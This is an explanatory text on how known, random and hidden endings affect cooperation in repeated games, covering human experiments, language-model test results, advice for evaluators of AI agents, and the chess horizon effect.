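The prisoner's dilemma allows a better reply, because the result can be proved without considering situations that the players don't reach. If two players' plans lead to any cooperation, there is a last round in which at least one of them cooperates. That player could instead defect in that round and every later one. This gains at least 1 point in that round and loses nothing later, because the partner was going to defect in all the later rounds anyway, so the original plans were not an equilibrium. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* states that every equilibrium leads to defection throughout when the number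 of rounds is known, although a very small departure from common knowledge of that number allows cooperation.

This reply does not defend backward induction in the chain-store game. If the chain plans to fight every entrant and every competitor stays out, no player can gain by changing plan alone, because nobody tests the threat. Only backward induction rules out this combination of plans, so the objection is more damaging in this game.

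The better reply still assumes that each player correctly predicts the partner's plan. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, recommended dropping that assumption in games where players move in turn. Each player would instead assign a probability to every later choice and then reason backwards, as a single agent would in an uncertain environment. A player's best choice then depends on their beliefs about the others.

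Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use a simple measure that brings such beliefs into the prisoner's dilemma. It compares two plans: always defecting, and cooperating until the partner defects. The measure is the chance of meeting a partner with the cooperative plan at which both plans earn the same on average. For a game of *H* rounds, this break-even chance is

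$$p^* = \frac{\ell}{(H-1) + \ell - g}$$

Here *g* is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and *ℓ* is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Both are divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *g* is 1 and *ℓ* is 0.5, so the break-even chance is 100% in a two-round game, 20% in a four-round game and about 6% in a ten-round game. It falls because each extra round adds to the rewards of cooperating, while a defector can exploit a player following the cooperative plan only once.

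Players' beliefs seem to be accurate enough for this to matter. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do, and the players' predictions were generally accurate.

### What people do when they know the last round

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Selten and Stoecker had 35 students play 25 games of ten rounds each, changing partners after every game. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs per round, and mutual defection paid 10. If only one defected, that player got 145 and the partner lost 50.

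The students first had to learn to cooperate. In the first five games, only 18% of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then stopped for good once either of them defected. In the last five games, 96% did.

Between the thirteenth game and the twenty-fifth, the average round in which students intended to first defect fell from 9.2 to 7.4, or about one round earlier every seven games. (Students who never intended to defect counted as round 11.) The students played in separate groups of six, and by the last game the group averages ranged from 5.5 to 9.0. These figures are partly estimates because, when a student's partner defected first, the researchers had to infer the student's intention from written comments, stated expectations and earlier games.

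A simple learning rule matched most of what the students did. Those whose partner defected before them, or in the same round, either kept their planned round of defection or moved it one round earlier. Those who defected first either kept it or moved it one round later, since the partner might have cooperated for longer. Only 21 of 585 reactions went in the opposite direction to the rule. Selten and Stoecker count the slow learning as evidence against the theory of Kreps and colleagues, which predicts that players will behave like experienced players from the first game.

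Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested that theory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each participant made 200 choices. Some played 20 games of ten rounds, and others changed partners after every round, so they could not build a reputation. Two further groups also played ten-round games, but their partner might be a computer playing tit-for-tat, with a 50% chance in one group and a 0.1% chance in the other. People cooperated most when the chance was 50% and least when they changed partners every round, as the theory predicts. But those who changed partners still cooperated to some extent, which Andreoni and Miller attribute to "homemade altruism" that people bring with them.

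An experiment described in Embrey and colleagues' online appendix also counts against the theory. Cox and others (2015) showed some players their partner's record from an earlier game. This should have reduced the doubt that a false reputation depends on, but people cooperated more.

Andreoni and Miller's results also seemed to contradict those of Selten and Stoecker. In Andreoni and Miller's ordinary ten-round games, players first defected later as they gained practice, on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

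Embrey and colleagues explain how both results can be right. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one in New York, in which students played 20 or 30 games with changing partners. Some students played four-round games and others eight-round games. In each round, each player got 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. A lone defector got 63 and the partner 22 with the easy payoffs, compared with 87 and 5 with the difficult payoffs. The table shows what the students did from the sixteenth game on.

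| Payoffs and length | Break-even chance | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in last round | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% | 1.3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% | 3.1 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% | 1.7 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% | 5.3 |

Almost nobody cooperated in the last round, whatever the payoffs or length, but cooperation in the first round varied widely. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle rows would have the same break-even chance. If people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation in round 1 than the shorter one. Over the whole experiment, the difference was not statistically significant. Longer games seem to encourage people to start cooperating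 mainly by making cooperation more valuable.

Practice had two opposite effects on when players first defected. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With experience, more of them settled on a threshold: they cooperated until a chosen round, unless their partner defected first, and then defected until the end. This removed many early defections, so the average first defection came later. Meanwhile, players who already used thresholds slowly moved them earlier. In the easy eight-round game, leaving aside pairs in which someone defected in the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

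The number of games in a test can therefore determine which effect an evaluator sees. In the easy eight-round game, students cooperated in 48% of all choices in the first game, 61% in the eighth and 52% in the thirtieth. Someone who stopped after eight games would have concluded that practice makes people cooperate more.

Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games to estimate what would happen later. After 1,000 easy eight-round games, more than 80% of simulated players still cooperated in round 1, but only about 20% did in round 4 and 1% in round 8. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. The payoffs determined how fast cooperation unravelled more than the way people learned did. When they gave the difficult payoffs to the simulated players from the easy eight-round game, cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games.

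### Four hundred games with the same people

A laboratory session is too short to show whether the creep ever stops. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) therefore ran an online experiment for 20 weekdays, reported in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, each playing up to 400 ten-round games with randomly drawn partners. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1, which give a break-even chance of 11%.

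Players defected earlier and earlier for about a week, but from day 7 on, the researchers detected no significant day-to-day change in when players first defected. Players cooperated in more than 84% of choices across the whole experiment.

The players had split into two groups. About 60% at first cooperated for as long as their partner did, but later began defecting first in round 10, then in round 9, and in some cases in round 8 or 7. The other 40%, whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, almost never defected first, even though this earned them clearly less than the rest from the second day on. Their presence made it worthwhile for the others to cooperate for most of the game, because a player who defected early might lose several rounds of mutual cooperation.

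A simulation supports this explanation. Without any resilient cooperators, cooperation unravelled back to round 1 within 400 games. When 40% of the simulated players were resilient cooperators, cooperation was still stable after 4,000 games. It collapsed completely when their share was below about 10%.

The real players were unusually cooperative from the start and could guess that they would meet the same people again, so a population of strangers might not settle at the same point. Cooperation also rose after breaks. In round 9, it was about 17 percentage points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before, so cooperation may unravel less over several short sessions than over one long session with the same number of games.

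### Making a prediction

An evaluator should first check whether a single round of the game has more than one equilibrium with different payoffs. If it does, backward induction alone does not predict that cooperation will collapse. If the round has only one equilibrium, the break-even chance gives a rough idea of how many experienced players will cooperate at the start. In the New York experiment, about 20% cooperated in round 1 when the break-even chance was 100%, about half when it was 41%, and nearly 90% when it was 19%.

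The break-even chance is only loosely related to how often people cooperate. One of Friedman and Oprea's eight-round games had a break-even chance of 57%, yet 67% of players cooperated in round 1 the last time they played it. These players had also played with easier payoffs in the same session, which may have encouraged them to cooperate.

Behaviour in the last round depends more on who is playing. Most experienced players defect in it, but in the long experiment between 15% and 20% of games had no defection. The last round is also the most informative for finding resilient cooperators, because a player who cooperates only to protect a reputation no longer has a reason to.

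For a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the break-even chance is about 6%. If the players behave like the people in these experiments, there will be scattered defections in early rounds during the first few games. After about 20 games with changing partners, more than 80% should cooperate in round 1, and cooperation should typically break down around round 8. If both players cooperate for seven rounds and then defect, each earns 24 points, much closer to the 30 for full cooperation than to the 10 that backward induction predicts. Over the next hundred games, the breakdown may move one or two rounds earlier, depending on how many players refuse to defect first.

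Cooperation may unravel faster among players who reason more carefully. In a 2016 experiment by Kagel and McGee, teams of two discussed each move before making it. They defected earlier than individuals, and their cooperation broke down sooner with practice. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing.

Shortening the game changes the prediction more than anything else. With the same payoffs but only two rounds, the break-even chance is 100%, so cooperating has a lower expected payoff than defecting even when the partner is almost certain to reciprocate. In the two-round games that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, only 13% or 14% of experienced players cooperated in round 1. An evaluator who cut a ten-round test to two rounds to save money could see cooperation nearly vanish with the same players.

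## Choosing a known, hidden or random end for a repeated game

An evaluator has to decide how long a repeated game lasts and what to tell the players about its length. With a known end, the players know how many rounds there will be. With a random end, they know the chance that the game will stop after each round, but not when it will stop. With a hidden end, they know neither the number of rounds nor the chance of stopping. Players act on the length they expect, so a ten-round game can go very differently under each rule.

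### Why a random end can support cooperation

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. If there is always some chance of another round, it has no starting point, and a player who defects now risks losing cooperation later.

Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ. (This is the usual symbol for the continuation probability and has nothing to do with Ana's doubt about Ben.) The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both players use a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for the rest of the game. A player who keeps cooperating expects a total of

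$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \cdots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, which comes to

$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \cdots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

The expected length of the game is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is two rounds at this threshold. Perfect reasoners could therefore cooperate in a game they expect to last only two rounds, although they would defect throughout a game known to last 1,000.

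If the game has the same chance of ending after every round, the possible end still matters to the players, but it matters equally in every round, so there is no particular round at which cooperation should break down. This changes if the players know the maximum length. Suppose an evaluator draws the length at random between 7 and 15 rounds and tells the players the range. Any player who reaches round 15 knows that it is the last, so backward induction can start from there, even though only one game in nine gets that far.

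The threshold shows when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but defecting in every round is also an equilibrium at any δ. The break-even chance says more about what players will do. With a random end, the expected number of later rounds, δ/(1 − δ), takes the place of *H* − 1 in the formula:

$$p^* = \frac{\ell}{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} + \ell - g}$$

For the payoffs above, this gives 100% at δ = 0.5, 20% at 0.75 and about 6% at 0.9, the same values as for known ends of two, four and ten rounds. By this measure, a random end is no better than a known one at getting cooperation started. Its advantage should come later, when players with a known end get close to it.

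People cooperate more when the end is random. In 2005, the economist Pedro Dal Bó ran games with students in which a dice roll decided whether to continue, and compared them with games of a known length equal to the expected length of the dice games. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports that students cooperated about 10% of the time in both kinds of game when there was just one round. With two expected rounds, they cooperated 27.4% of the time in the dice games and 10.1% in the games of known length. With four, the rates were 37.6% and 21.4%.

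### Axelrod's two tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod changed from a known end to a random one between the two computer tournaments he describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited researchers to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. In the first tournament, every game had 200 moves, and the entrants knew this when they wrote their programs. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won.

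Because the game's length was known, some otherwise cooperative programs defected in the last few moves, when the opponent had little or no time to respond. Axelrod wanted to call a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, so he had to allow for these late defections in his definition.

In the second tournament, each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so the continuation probability was 0.99654. Axelrod chose this number to make the median length 200 moves (0.99654 to the power 200 is about one half). The mean is longer, at 289 moves, because a few games run for a very long time.

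Instead of drawing a separate length for every game, Axelrod drew five lengths (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and had every pair of programs play one game of each, so no program could gain from being drawn into longer games than its rivals. But five draws are too few to give a reliable average, and these averaged 151 moves, about half the expected length. An evaluator who copies this method should draw more lengths and keep them where the agents cannot read them.

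Tit-for-tat won again, and Axelrod reports that the random end avoided end effects. But comparing the two tournaments doesn't isolate the effect of the ending rule, because the second had 62 entries instead of 14, and its entrants had read about the results of the first.

### Getting enough rounds from a random end

Random endings make many games very short. At δ = 0.75, a quarter of games end after one round and only 42% reach a fourth. An evaluator who wants to see how agents respond to a betrayal in round 3 has to throw away most of the runs.

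Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) proposed a block design as a solution in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*. Players complete a block of rounds before they learn whether the game has already ended. If it ended in round 2, only the first two rounds count towards their pay. If it did not end during the block, they play another. With blocks of four rounds, every game yields at least four rounds of data.

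The block design should not change how a player who cares only about pay behaves. In round 3, either the game has already ended and the choice does not affect pay, or it is still running with the usual chance of continuing. The player should therefore treat every round as if it counts. However, Fréchette and Yuksel found that people cooperated more with ordinary random termination than with their block design, so an evaluator should not pool results from the two.

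Both designs also depend on how players feel about risk. The threshold of 0.5 comes from comparing expected totals, which treats an even chance of 3 points as equal to a certain 1.5. At δ = 0.5, cooperating and defecting both give an expected total of 6. But half of all games end after one round, leaving a cooperator with 3 points and a defector with 5. The cooperator's total also varies more, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points compared with 1.4 for the defector. A player who dislikes risk would therefore defect at δ = 0.5 and cooperate only at a higher δ.

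The block design does not solve this problem, because a random draw still decides how many rounds count. The simplest precaution is to choose a δ far from the threshold. At δ = 0.9, for example, cooperating yields an expected total of 30 and defecting only 14, so a mildly risk-averse agent should still prefer to cooperate.

### Letting late moves extend the game

Another option is to let the end depend on what the players do. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compares a rule of this kind with a fixed end. At the time, eBay closed its auctions at a fixed moment, while Amazon's auctions closed only when the scheduled time had passed and nobody had bid for ten minutes.

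eBay and Amazon both let people enter a maximum bid and then bid for them automatically up to that limit, so nobody had to wait until the end to compete. Even so, the last bid came in the final five minutes in 40% of eBay's computer auctions and 59% of its antiques auctions, compared with about 3% of Amazon's auctions in each category.

eBay auctions closed at a fixed time, so a very late bid gave rivals no time to respond, whereas on Amazon it gave them at least ten more minutes. More experienced bidders tended to bid later on eBay but not on Amazon, which suggests that people learned to use the fixed deadline. The two sites also had different buyers and sellers, but Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth later found the same contrast in a laboratory experiment where people bid under one closing rule or the other.

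An evaluator could use Amazon's rule in a test of negotiating agents, for example by adding three turns whenever an agent makes a new offer near the deadline. This removes the advantage of making an offer that the others have no time to answer. But agents can then prolong the run, so the evaluator needs a cap on cost. If the agents know about the cap, it becomes the new deadline.

### Language models that know the last round

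*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest test of language models in repeated games with a known end. It covers 25 models from seven developers and includes ten games about cooperation, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso told the models at the start that they would play ten rounds and reminded them each round which one they were in. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, averaged over the cooperation games.

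| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the clearest end effect. It cooperated in at least 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth. Affonso compares this with the reputation-building in Kreps and colleagues' theory. A simpler rule, "defect in the last round", would produce the same figures. Running the same game with 5, 10 and 20 rounds would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a player managing a reputation might defect earlier in some games than in others.

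GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time from the start, so its cooperation rate could hardly fall at the end. A near-zero cooperation rate in round 10 therefore shows an end effect only if the rate was higher in earlier rounds. An evaluator who looked only at the last round would put GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro in the same group.

None of these models shows the gradual unravelling that appears when people play many games in a row. The models started each game with no memory of previous ones, so they could not learn from one game to defect earlier in the next. An agent that keeps a memory between games might learn to defect earlier.

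The results also vary widely between versions of a model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 8.3% of choices overall, and Gemini 3 Flash in 56.8%. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. All these companies have since released newer models, which an evaluator would have to test.

### Does Claude value cooperation for itself?

The two Claude Opus models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in more than half of their final rounds, when cooperating could no longer earn anything in return. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and points out that fairness and mutual benefit appear in their written reasoning even in round 10. He also accepts that they may not apply backward induction to these decisions.

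The models' responses to their opponents make the first explanation less convincing. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated but only 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, so it does not value cooperation regardless of what the other player does. It might value fairness or returning favours, or it might be following a rule close to tit-for-tat without considering the round number.

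Such a rule could explain the whole result. If Opus 4.6 responded to its opponents in round 10 as it did on average, and 59% of them had cooperated in round 9, it would cooperate in 57% of final rounds. The 59% figure is plausible because Opus 4.6 itself cooperated in 56% of games in round 9, and many of its opponents copied its moves or punished defection.

Those opponents were all simple programs with fixed strategies. Affonso did not have the most advanced models play one another, and each of them played each opponent only once in each type of game. The 57% figure comes from 72 games, so chance alone could move it by about 11 percentage points in either direction. It would also change with a different mixture of opponents.

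The average also combines games with different incentives. In one, players harvest a shared resource, and everybody gets nothing if they take more than 70 units in total. A selfish player should take less in the last round if the others are likely to take a lot, so some of the apparent cooperation in that game may be self-interest. The prisoner's dilemma results alone would be better evidence.

An evaluator could test the explanations more directly by looking only at games in which the opponent has cooperated in all nine earlier rounds. The evaluator could also ask a separate copy of the model which choice earns more in round 10. If the copy answers correctly and the playing model still cooperates, it is less likely that the model cooperates because it misunderstands the incentive. The evaluator could then increase the gain from defecting. A model that values cooperation should give up some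 points for it, while one that only copies its opponent should not react to the size of the gain.

A single-round game with a stranger would also help, because there is no earlier move to copy. Zheng and colleagues ran such games with older models, and Claude 3.7 cooperated in only 25% of them. This is weak evidence about the 4.6 models, particularly because the instructions asked the model to play a student earning money. But it shows that a Claude model can cooperate much less when it has no history of cooperation to continue.

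### Small models and the type of ending

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studied smaller models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so its contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained.

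In one version, Teo told the models that the game had ten rounds. In another, he told them that it had no fixed end and an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round in the second version. The smaller models and those without instruction tuning contributed the same in both.

With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, the game has an expected length of five rounds. The largest model therefore contributed more in the game that would probably be shorter. It seems to have responded to the type of ending rather than the expected number of rounds.

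Yet the same model hardly reacted to the last round itself. Even when Teo added the sentence "This is the final round", the model kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). In the human data Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose.

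Teo concludes that the models recall a typical response to each category of game rather than working out the consequences of being in a particular round. The results fit that account, but they come from one family of fairly small models. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change in round 10 shows that some larger models respond to the last round. An evaluator should therefore check separately whether an agent reacts to the announcement of a fixed end and whether it reacts when that end arrives.

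### Language models that know the odds

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), models from Google and OpenAI played the prisoner's dilemma against each other and against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The models knew the chance that the game would stop after each round. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next.

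| Chance of stopping after each round | Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the threshold for grim trigger is 0.5. As the theory predicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in most rounds at the two settings above the threshold and almost never at the setting below it. Three settings are too few to show whether it would switch at 0.5 or elsewhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

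GPT-4o-mini seems to have become more cooperative as further rounds became less likely, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as the opposite of what game theory recommends. This may be because shorter games have a larger share of first moves, when GPT-4o-mini tends to cooperate. When games last 1.3 rounds on average, about three-quarters of moves are first moves. In longer games, more of its moves come after an opponent has defected, and it usually retaliates. Its overall cooperation rate could therefore rise as games get shorter without any change in how it responds to a given situation.

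Comparing only first moves would avoid this problem, and is a good rule for any test with random endings, because changing the odds of ending also changes which rounds make up the average. The low figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash is more reliable. Most of all moves were first moves, so a model that cooperated in only 2.2% of moves must have been defecting from the start.

GPT-4o-mini's trusting strategy did very badly. In the tournament with a 75% chance of stopping, the model disappeared after the second phase, and by the fifth, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because different players survived in different tournaments, the models also faced different opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so some of the differences between settings may be due to which players survived.

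The models also wrote an explanation for each move. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the possible end in nearly all of the explanations sampled from the 75% tournament. In the 25% tournament, it cooperated in 62.5% of the moves where it mentioned the end and 81.6% of those where it did not. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that reasoning about the end affects the model's choices. But the model might also mention the end more often when it already has a reason to defect, such as a defection by the opponent in the previous round. Giving it identical histories with different odds of ending would distinguish between these two possibilities.

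Random lengths also made some scores hard to interpret. In the 10% tournaments, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 24.6 points per game against grim trigger, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 21.9 despite cooperating slightly more. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this partly to chance differences in game length. Giving every model the same set of lengths, as Axelrod did, would have removed that source of error.

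### The same game with dice or a fixed length

Zheng and colleagues repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six language models, which allows a direct comparison between a known end and stated odds of continuing. As a control, they told the models in one version that the game had exactly one round, and in another gave them the instructions for a dice game in which the chance of continuing was zero. The two games differ only in wording.

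| Player | One round, known | Dice, no chance of continuing | Four rounds, known | Dice, 75% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 21.1% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 100.0% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| o1 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 65.9% |
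| People | 10.3% | 9.2% | 21.4% | 37.6% |

On average, the models cooperated 16.2% of the time in the known one-round game and 33.3% of the time in the equivalent dice game. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models overreact to wording that suggests a future, but nearly all of the difference comes from the two Claude models. The other four averaged 8.6% in the one-round game and 9.4% in the dice game.

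Claude 3.5's cooperation seems to depend on the dice instructions and hardly at all on the odds of continuing. It cooperated in 98.7% of choices when the dice gave a 75% chance of continuing, and in only 30.5% when the game had a known end of four rounds. In the control, where the dice instructions remained but the game was certain to stop, it cooperated just as often as it did with a 75% chance. Without this control, an evaluator could read the rest of the table as showing a very strong response to the random end.

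The models as a group also didn't cooperate more when the game was more likely to continue. In this game, mutual cooperation earned each player 65 points, mutual defection 35 and defecting alone 100, so the threshold for grim trigger is (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54. Raising the continuation probability from 0.5 to 0.75 crosses that threshold. People cooperated more at the higher probability, but the models' average cooperation rate fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.8%.

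Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Zheng and colleagues did not test, responded strongly to the odds in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. So there is no general answer to whether language models take stated odds into account. An evaluator who wants a random end should first run the model at two very different continuation probabilities and check that its first moves differ.

### Language models that know nothing about the end

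Hiding the end of a repeated game may not prevent end effects, because players can still guess when the last round will come. The evaluator doesn't know what they guess. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) show how much trouble this can cause in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, which corrects their own earlier version from March 2026.

Every game of the prisoner's dilemma had 15 rounds, and the models saw the number of the current round but no information about the end. The first version wrongly described a random length between 7 and 15 rounds, with a maximum known to the players, and so compared the models with the prediction of backward induction. That prediction does not apply when the players do not know which round is last.

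The right prediction depends on how long each model expected the game to last. A model that expected a long game had good reason to cooperate, but one that guessed it would stop after ten rounds, perhaps because many published experiments do, had good reason to defect in round 10. The records don't show whether a given move was sensible or a mistake for the model that made it.

The correction also removed an apparent end effect. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76% as the games went on. Much of this fall came from one model, Kimi K2, which often used up its limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning before it could answer. The software recorded the resulting empty answers as defections in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves, and the first version mistakenly praised the model for its "strategic defection timing".

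Among the valid answers, models cooperated 94.5% of the time in the first two rounds, 89.4% in rounds 9 and 10, and 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15. If many models had expected the game to stop after round 10, cooperation should have dipped around then and recovered afterwards. The averages show no clear dip, so probably few models expected this. But the averages don't show whether the models that cooperated expected many more rounds or would have cooperated even in a known last round.

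An evaluator who has to hide the end can try to measure these beliefs. The evaluator can pause the game at several points, give a separate copy of the agent the same history, and ask the copy how likely another round is. Using a copy avoids drawing the playing agent's attention to the end. The copy's answer may not match what guides the agent's moves, but asking is better than assuming that an agent with no information about the end has no expectations about it.

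### Matching the rule to the question

An evaluator can best measure how much a known end changes an agent's behaviour by running the same game under two rules. One group of runs could have a stated length of ten rounds and the other a stated 90% chance of continuing after each round, which gives the same expected length. Adding a one-round game with each set of instructions would show how much of any difference comes from the wording. The evaluator should compare the same rounds under both rules and record invalid answers separately from real moves.

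| Ending rule | When to use it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Known number of rounds | To see whether an agent plans for the last round, or still cooperates when it has nothing more to gain | Cooperation may break down well before the end, and the results may not apply to games without a known last round |
| Random end with stated odds | To study cooperation when another round is always possible | Many games are very short, a known maximum brings back the last round, and some models respond to the wording but not the odds |
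| Random end in blocks | To study the same question with a guaranteed number of rounds per game | The instructions are more complicated, and people cooperate less than with an ordinary random end |
| Late moves extend the game | To prevent last-second moves that nobody can answer | Agents can prolong the run, and a known cap becomes a new deadline |
| Hidden end | To imitate a user who never mentions how long the task will last | Agents form their own guesses, so the evaluator cannot say what the best behaviour would be |

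## Telling a short lookahead from a real deadline

An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can have thousands of steps left and still behave like one that is running out of time, because both ignore whatever comes after a certain point. The short-sighted agent's planning limit moves forward a step each time it acts, while a deadline stays fixed. An evaluator who confuses the two may blame the length of the test for a fault that will persist in deployment.

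### How a chess program looks ahead

Chess programs are useful for studying the difference because a programmer can set exactly how far ahead they search. In minimax search, the classic method, the program tries each legal move, each reply and so on, assuming that both players choose their best moves. It usually cannot reach the end of the game, so it stops after a fixed number of plies (single moves by one player) and estimates the value of each position it has reached.

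In symbols, the value of position *s* to the player whose turn it is, searched to a depth of *d* plies, is

$$V_d(s) = \max_a \left[-V_{d-1}(s')\right], \qquad V_0(s) = e(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other. This is backward induction again, with the evaluation $e(s)$ as the terminal value. A simple evaluation adds up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

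Looking further ahead takes much more computation. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, puts the average number of legal moves at about 35, so a full six-ply search has to evaluate some 1.8 billion positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the choice. If the program always tries the best move first, pruning cuts the number to about 86,000. Even then, every two extra plies multiply the work by about 35.

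### Delaying a loss

Hans Berliner named the resulting fault the horizon effect. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) traces it to the interaction between the evaluation and the rule for stopping the search. The evaluation does not include losses that come after the last ply searched, so a program can improve its score by postponing a loss it cannot prevent past that point.

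Suppose White's bishop is trapped, and a program playing White searches four plies. Black can capture the bishop on the fourth. White can give up a pawn that Black must spend a move taking, which delays the bishop's capture by two plies. White has two such pawns.

| Turn | Pawns already given up | Score if White accepts the loss | Score if White gives up another pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
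| 2 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | −5 | No such pawn left |

On each of the first two turns, the program gives up a pawn, which loses 1 point but appears to save 2. As a result, it ends at −5 instead of −3.

A six-ply search would reduce the damage. It reaches the capture after one sacrifice but not after two, so two sacrifices score −2, while accepting the loss scores −3, and the program gives up the first pawn. On the next turn only one sacrifice is left, so the search reaches the capture either way and the program accepts the loss at −4. An eight-ply search finds the capture in every line, so the program accepts the loss at −3 immediately.

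The sacrifice would be correct if the game really stopped after four plies and the players were scored on their remaining pieces. White would then finish at −1, and searching further would not change the best move.

Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives a similar position from real chess. A black pawn attacks White's bishop, and if the bishop retreats, another pawn can advance and trap it. A three-ply program playing White doesn't retreat immediately, but first pushes a pawn to attack a knight. Black takes that pawn, the bishop retreats, and the search stops before Black's other pawn can advance to trap it. On its next turn the program gives up a rook for a bishop for the same reason. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, until they had turned a position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

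An opponent could exploit the fault. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) republishes tricks that worked on chess computers in 1983. In one position, White loses to Black's pawns if White captures a trapped knight. If White moves the king away and leaves the knight trapped, the computer, playing Black, gives up its pawns one after another to postpone the capture, and the game is a draw.

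### Taking a gain too early

Berliner called these delays the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, the program takes a gain too soon, because a gain that arrives after the last ply adds nothing to the score.

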